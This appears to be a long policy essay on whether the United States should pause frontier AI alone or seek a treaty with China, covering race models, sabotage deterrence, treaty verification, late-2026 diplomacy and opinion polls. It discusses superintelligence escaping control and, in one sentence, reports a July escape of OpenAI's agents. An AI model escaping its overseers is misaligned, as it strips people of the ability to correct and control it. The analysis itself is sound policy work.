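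Chip controls are a large obstacle to trust. Chan says that the first rounds of controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese party-state and made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. A unilateral American strategy would combine restraint at home with denying chips to China, and Beijing would probably read the combination as an attempt to preserve American dominance at lower risk. Osgood wanted the side that moves first to show a sincere intention to reduce tensions, which is hard to do while tightening an embargo. If Washington relaxed the controls to appear sincere, China would catch up sooner, and the United States would have less time to pause.

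In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, decisive defeat. They may therefore feel no need to rush ahead as soon as America slows down. But this view also gives them less reason to stop. Mazarr recommends that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

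Chinese planners have as much reason to doubt an American promise to slow down AI development as American planners have to doubt China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States has never matched it, and American planners do not rely on it, because nothing would stop China from breaking it in a war.

Beijing would most likely respond to an American pause by welcoming it in public, offering to cooperate on testing and incident reports, and letting its companies continue developing AI. A matching slowdown would become more plausible if China had a serious AI accident of its own, or if the American pause survived a change of Congress or president. Washington could improve the odds by starting with a measure that Beijing could copy with little sacrifice. An age rule for the models used in AI research might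 qualify, though outsiders would find compliance much harder to check than the contents of a spray can.

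## Steering by winning the race or by threat

A country can slow its own AI development only while its lead lasts. The United States could instead try to build superintelligence first and then decide what everyone else may build, or it could threaten to wreck any foreign project that came close. Winning the race is the only unilateral policy that could, in theory, permanently replace a treaty.

### The case for winning

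The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to defeat any other state, even one with nuclear weapons.
2. The United States can be first.
3. It would use the advantage to make the world safe, for instance by stopping others from building dangerous AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as a leading supporter of trying to win the race. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In the same year, Amodei called on democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

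The first premise depends on automated AI research, because a lead of a few months otherwise seems too short for dominance. If AI systems could do a decade of research in a year, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed. By the time the follower had automated its own research, the leader might have weapons that the follower could not match. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want to prevent any such bid for dominance, but in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* they too think it could succeed in this way.

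Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a country could control others by winning the race. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that states can keep the computers that control their warheads off all outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A country could then be strong enough to win a war but unwilling to lose several of its cities in it. Mazarr doubts there will be a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks new discoveries will often take years to become useful products or weapons.

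The second premise is easier to defend, since American companies lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) objects that AI abilities spread too fast for any lead to last. A supporter can answer that the lead only has to last until automated research starts to speed up progress sharply, provided nobody steals the models first.

Supporters say least about the third premise. To make the world safe, the winner would have to keep control of its own superintelligence and then stop every other state from building one, by force if necessary. Other countries, and most Americans, would have to trust the few people in charge.

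### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. They also assume, as supporters of a race do, that governments understand this and care most about survival. They conclude that, on these assumptions, a race would defeat its own purpose.

If China believed that an American superintelligence would end its independence, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the Americans finished. Better security would not help, because China would keep pace by stealing from the project if its spies could get in, and would have only force left if they could not. The United States could escape this dilemma if China failed to see what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to hide its progress, but a project of that size would show up in electricity use and construction.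 Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

Two further dangers would remain even if China did nothing. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers' own forces if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the people in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army as over China. Supporters cannot easily avoid the first danger by assuming slower progress. Slower progress would leave more time for testing, but it would also let China keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

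Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. The table gives the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their published table has the 0s and 2s the other way round, which would make holding back best whatever the other side did. This version matches their explanation.)

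If Washington thinks China will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

But that result depends on giving a lone winner only 2 points. If a lone winner gets w points, the level of trust needed to make holding back the better choice is 1/(11 − w). It rises to 20% at w = 6 and 50% at w = 9, and from w = 10 upwards no amount of trust is enough. People who expect superintelligence to be easy to control, and who trust the American government with it, would choose a high w. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that racing is more dangerous than its supporters tend to admit, but it takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, and the choice between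 racing and holding back depends largely on that likelihood.

Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies that might build superintelligence also serve huge numbers of customers, often with the same kinds of chips.

### Why competitors skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

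Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n, since each team wins one time in n. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

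Knowing about the competition can make the race more dangerous. The table applies the model's formulas to e = 1 and μ = 2, where teams' abilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
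| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams have no information, neither has reason to take risks. When they have full information, a leader with a narrow margin cuts its precautions just enough to keep the other from overtaking it. At an enmity level of e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, and each team knowing only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

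Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out gradual races, uncertain information and the possibility that some teams feel more enmity than others. Teams in the model also cannot steal from each other, sabotage each other or sign an agreement, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. An American law could set such a minimum for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would limit how far they undercut each other on safety. It would not remove the pressure from China, and politicians who describe the competition as a fight for survival add to that pressure by raising enmity.

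### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let another build superintelligence unopposed. If the builder kept control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

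States would escalate in steps. They might first spy on a project and quietly corrupt its training runs, then attack it openly through computer networks, then bomb data centres or power plants, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Unlike the nuclear doctrine, in which a state retaliates after an attack, MAIM has a state strike first to stop a project it fears.

MAIM is unilateral in its simplest form, since each state limits the others with its own threats. The United States could use it during a pause to keep China from taking the lead. But China, despite having fewer chips and weaker models, could use it just as well against an American bid for dominance.

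For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They also suggest that governments explain in advance the steps by which they would escalate, agree on inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

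*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for this kind of sabotage: Allied operations against the Nazi nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. China and the United States could both answer sabotage with a nuclear strike on the saboteur's territory, which none of those earlier targets could have done.

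### Whether the threat would work

The red line may be too hard to see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, adds that a country could approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

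Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But events in 2026 favour the critics, because AI has taken over a growing share of the research at American companies with no obvious moment when a line was crossed, and METR could estimate the speed-up only with Anthropic's internal data.

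An attack would also have to reach many targets. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have limits too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. A company whose training run is corrupted can also go back to an earlier copy of the model.

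Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would slow a developer down. Sabotage may therefore delay a project without stopping it. That is a serious weakness for a country trying to prevent superintelligence for decades, but a country that wanted a one-year pause would need only a delay. The threat may also weaken over time. A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that if training efficiency triples every year, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today will cost about $4 million in five years, and developers could then train it secretly at far more sites.

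The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies became very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would be worse without agreed escalation ladders and red lines. They are right that a race would tempt states to attack anyway, but a government that publicly promises to attack will find it harder to back down.

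Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but even someone who finds the logic of MAIM persuasive could reasonably think it more likely to fail than to work.

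MAIM also conflicts with the plan to use a pause to improve security. The threat holds only if each country's projects stay open to spying and sabotage, which also leaves them open to theft. A Chinese agent with access to an American model might well choose to copy it rather than sabotage it. The United States could not both protect its lead from theft and leave its companies exposed enough to reassure Beijing.

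Mazarr would replace the threats with promises not to attack, but he does not propose restraint in developing AI. He also wants better intelligence on foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience: dispersed, well-defended data centres and a society that can withstand AI-enabled attacks. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike, not on threats to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say explicitly that it would neither win the race nor restrict its pace. Both proposals might make war less likely, but neither would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI.

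### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. Its monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, and American leaders tried to prolong it through secrecy, control of materials and an offer of international control.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the US government ownership of nearly all material that could fuel a bomb. It made information about bomb design secret by default, whoever discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets on with intent to harm the country. It also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then built its own by 1952. The law came too late to stop the Soviet Union, which already had much of what it needed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet agents a detailed description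 of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

The United States and Britain had also been trying since 1944 to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Partly because of this, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet miners found enough ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland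 abstaining, but it went no further. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and may never have intended to accept any plan.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. An American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later. On 20 September a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

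The American monopoly on the atomic bomb brought less power than the United States had hoped, and it did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. This was partly because the Americans had so few bombs, about a dozen in mid-1947 and none of them assembled, and partly because they were unwilling to use them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but President Truman rejected preventive war.

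This record counts against the idea that the first country to build superintelligence would quickly make the world safe. Truman had the lead and a plan for international control, but he would not do what enforcing it might have required. The CIA's mistake also suggests that it is risky to rely on spies to time an act of sabotage. An AI that has begun to design its successor could be even harder to detect than a nuclear test, which leaves fallout, because it may leave no trace outside the company.

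Supporters of a race can fairly reply that superintelligence would differ from a bomb in ways that help the winner. AI can help build better AI, so a lead might grow instead of shrinking. Truman could have stopped the Soviet programme only by killing huge numbers of people. A superintelligence might disable foreign data centres without killing anyone, and a president would find that much easier to order. Advanced chips are also harder to replace than uranium ore, which is found in many countries.

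Other differences make a race for superintelligence more dangerous than the race for the bomb. The Soviet Union could not have struck Los Alamos in 1945, but China could strike an American data centre before the work there was finished. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the present American lead in AI is four to eight months. A superintelligence could also act on its own, which the bomb could not do however badly governments handled it.

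Baruch made his offer after one side had the weapon, which made the order of disarmament almost impossible to settle. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up something its rival lacked. But a treaty that froze AI at today's level would still leave China behind, much as Baruch's plan would have left the Americans with the most experience in building a bomb.

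## What a treaty could do that one country cannot

Restraint at home lasts only as long as the American lead, and threats against foreign projects could end in war. A treaty could remove that time limit, because the countries that might overtake the United States would have to slow down too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the fullest draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely, which they think could take decades.

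### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if all members agreed. A technical body would set the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

The main limits apply to training runs, measured by the number of computing operations they use.

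| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. People could keep using existing models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

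To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into declared, monitored data centres. Anyone could still own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, making a secret training run with that few chips impractical.

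Better algorithms would gradually undermine that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

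The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips. The leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without being noticed.

### How each side would check the other

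Chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run one, so slow cables between them would let a data centre run models for customers but not train large ones. Inspectors could also install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's account. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Each country would also have to open suspected secret sites within 24 hours of a request, up to 20 times a year, but the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this lets China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could keep spying on each other, but neither would have a guaranteed right to enter the other's sites. Negotiators would have to fix this before either country could rely on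 the inspections.

AI's progress since 2025 has created a bigger problem. The draft concentrates on training because inspectors can verify training much more easily than the use of existing models. In August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, but by October 2026 METR had found that AI was probably the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore also have to stop countries from using existing models for banned research. Inspectors would have to pick that research out of an enormous amount of ordinary programming, without reading private data or military secrets.

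If a country openly broke the rules, the others would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware, and all parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The draft keeps the threats of MAIM but adds inspections and rules about when to attack. It would still be risky to rely on a nuclear power's promise not to retaliate while its data centres were under attack.

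Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could use for repression, and the United States would lose its lead. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and doubt that a short pause would make superintelligence safe. Someone who expects researchers to solve the main safety problems within a year or two has much less reason to accept them.

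### How a treaty could end

Countries are more likely to sign a treaty if they can leave it, but they are less likely to rely on it if others can leave easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover countries that want to leave early, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

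An AI treaty needs better rules for how it ends because most of its supporters want the limits to be temporary. A fixed end date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the level of risk, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Ending the limits when experts agree that AI is safe enough would tie them to the risk, but governments may disagree about which experts to trust or how much risk to accept.

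Finke recommends imposing limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end the treaty. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could leave in time if a country outside the treaty began building enough compute to catch up.

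The MIRI draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A country that left would also have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. Finke's terms would be much easier to sign, but they would give other members only four months to respond to a country that might have prepared in secret. MIRI's terms would offer more security, but it is hard to imagine the Senate approving a treaty that the United States could leave only by dismantling most of its AI industry.

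### The two routes compared

| | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | Six months to about a year | Years, possibly decades |
| Who must agree | Washington | Washington and Beijing, then most other countries |
| What inspectors must withstand | Cheating by companies | Cheating by governments |
| Other countries | Restricted mainly through chip controls | Members accept limits, and outsiders face sanctions or force |
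| If it collapses | Rivals have caught up or nearly so | Huge stocks of chips may be free for a race |

Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months, half the AI Futures Project's estimate. Six months is roughly the present capability gap, so their figure doesn't account for Chinese progress slowing when there is less American work to copy. Even a year would be far too short if making superintelligence safe takes decades. A treaty between only the United States and China would not last that long either because, according to the draft, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore calls for nearly every country to join.

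A treaty could come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Frightened governments could move faster, but they would still have to agree on inspectors and find each other's chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips at first because nobody could verify what the chips were being used for. Evaluators working inside the United States could start with much simpler checks.

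A treaty that lasted ten years could end more dangerously than a one-year American pause, because countries would have had more time to stockpile chips. To prevent a sudden race, the AI Futures Project has proposed including "mutually assured compute destruction" in an international deal.

### Whether acting alone is disarmament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes a US-only ban on new data centres. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, call such a ban unilateral disarmament. They argue that it would weaken the United States economically and militarily, and that China would have no reason to stop. American companies could also build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms instead. They cite an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that may have cost $43,000 to train, now costs $73.

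These objections to banning construction are good, but they are weaker against other forms of restraint. A cap on research compute would also cover existing data centres, and an age rule would slow work on algorithms by denying researchers the newest models. Neither would stop companies from serving customers or the armed forces, so the country would keep much of the strength that Leahy and Alfour want to protect. Their point about China applies to any unilateral limit, though one lasting a few months would use up only part of the American lead.

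Leahy and Alfour do think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable AI would threaten that country's government first. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as chips and current models, which have many other uses. But a ban on only finished superintelligence would do little to slow the work leading up to it. The July letter was mainly about automated AI research, which falls between superintelligence and its precursors. A country that banned this research would address the danger earlier, but it would also give up some of the commercial and military strength that ControlAI does not want America to give up alone.

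Their solution is a treaty whose rules take effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. That condition protects countries from being the only one to stop, but if AI companies faced no other limits, they could continue at full speed until the last necessary country joined. The United States banned most CFC sprays before the Montreal Protocol, and a conditional AI treaty would not prevent it from limiting its own companies first.

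### Which should come first

In 2025, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, argued that working domestic governance should come before an international agreement. The practical case for this order is strong, because a government that cannot measure how its own companies use their compute would struggle to prove to China that it was keeping a treaty. The AI Futures Project would also start domestically, to gain experience.

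Only part of that experience would carry over to a treaty. Evaluators inside OpenAI can probably assume that the company will not secretly alter thousands of chips, but inspectors in a foreign country cannot assume this of a government. Those inspectors would need tamper-resistant equipment, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. The United States should therefore develop that equipment while it is still testing domestic limits. MIRI also suggests building its treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust between countries.

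Acting alone could also reduce the pressure for a treaty. If American rules prevented visible accidents for a year, politicians might decide the problem was solved, much as David Sacks did after six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. But American companies bound by strict rules at home would have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad.

The third possibility is to use domestic limits as leverage. An unconditional pause would weaken the American bargaining position for the reasons Hoel gave in discussing pollution. Washington could preserve some leverage by keeping an escape clause, and by starting with moderate limits and offering stricter ones, or access to American compute, if China accepted inspections.

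An American pause could be worthwhile even if it made a treaty less likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pause gains one year and a treaty gains ten. Each percentage point of a treaty's probability then adds a tenth of a year on average, so the pause gains more expected time than it loses unless it lowers the chance of a treaty by more than ten points. It cannot do that if the chance is below 10% to begin with, though a badly timed pause could if serious negotiations were close to succeeding. This calculation treats every year as equally valuable, but under present conditions it favours starting with an American pause.

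### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with communication and testing, not the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments were planning their first AI dialogue under Trump. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks when he proposed the system in September. Excluding export controls made a small agreement easier, but it also left out the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in exchange for a slowdown.

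Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term "AI".

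As of mid-November, officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, and regular use might build some trust. But each government would still decide what to report, so the channel could not verify a pause.

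Trump has rejected closer cooperation. On 26 September, just after the summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi's position is more favorable to a treaty, but he has had to give up little for it so far. As long as Trump refuses, Xi can call for cooperation without offering to slow Chinese companies.

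Other governments have tried to act without the two leading AI powers. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

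The Paris Call may help companies share information, and Guterres's appeal gives smaller countries a deadline to cite. Neither can limit frontier development without the United States, and Trump opposes both global rules and a domestic slowdown. Congress could in theory pass domestic limits over his veto, but it cannot negotiate a treaty in his place.

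## What the public thinks about slowing AI alone

Congress is unlikely to limit AI development over Trump's veto unless many members believe their voters want a slowdown. The American polls that seem to show this measure four different things: worry about AI, a wish for slower progress, support for rules with a stated downside, and support for rules even if China gains. Slowing down alone depends mostly on the last of these, which pollsters have measured least.

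### Worry about AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt.

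People can worry about AI without supporting any particular policy. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears misuse most might be satisfied with safeguards on released models, whereas slowing AI mainly addresses the danger of losing control of it.

Much of the worry predates the events of summer 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July and Amodei's essay seem to have had little effect on this expectation, though they may have changed opinions on catastrophic risk, which the question doesn't cover.

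### The wish for slower progress

From 24 to 28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said it was too fast, 8% said too slow, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly.

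People who think AI is developing too fast may still oppose a pause, and support for one depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% of 1,509 adults in summer 2025 favoured pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Respondents could only support the pause, oppose it or say they were unsure. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

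The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The survey compared a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, with two alternatives. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

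| Alternative on offer | Support for a pause, stop or ban | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing the idea | 67% | Verasight |
| No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Continuing because of AI's benefits | 48% | Politico, in Landymore |
| Slowing down, among other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

Most Americans would apparently accept a pause if the only alternative were doing nothing. But politicians who opposed a pause could probably win over many of its supporters by offering binding standards, which might barely slow AI development. Amodei's November principles are closer to what this majority wants than the AI Futures Project's halt is.

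### Rules that slow development

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a nationally representative survey that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) ran in 2025. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to maintain its rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed "more slowly", 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, and 9% opposed it.

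Small changes in wording would hardly reverse majorities this large. However, neither question specifies the size of the delay. Developing AI "more slowly" could mean testing a model for two weeks before release or stopping training for a year. Gallup's word "maintain" also suggests that rules already exist, which makes keeping them sound normal. The United States had no federal law limiting frontier development in 2025, so a real slowdown would have needed new rules.

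### When China might gain

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option didn't mention falling behind, so voters could have chosen it while assuming that the United States would still lead. The result therefore doesn't show that voters would accept falling behind, though it is often taken as proof that they would.

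Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, described the downside more directly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less keen, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. The firm announced these results without percentages, so the majority may be slim. In March 2025, it had found a similar majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

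The main counter-example comes from an older survey. For *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked American adults in May 2024 whether the United States should develop AI rapidly to ensure that it had the world's most powerful systems, or develop it responsibly, even if slowing down let "other countries like China take the lead". More chose rapid development (43%) than responsible development (35%). One Republican who chose responsible development explained that he saw China as a threat, but thought America could deal with China better than with AI running amok.

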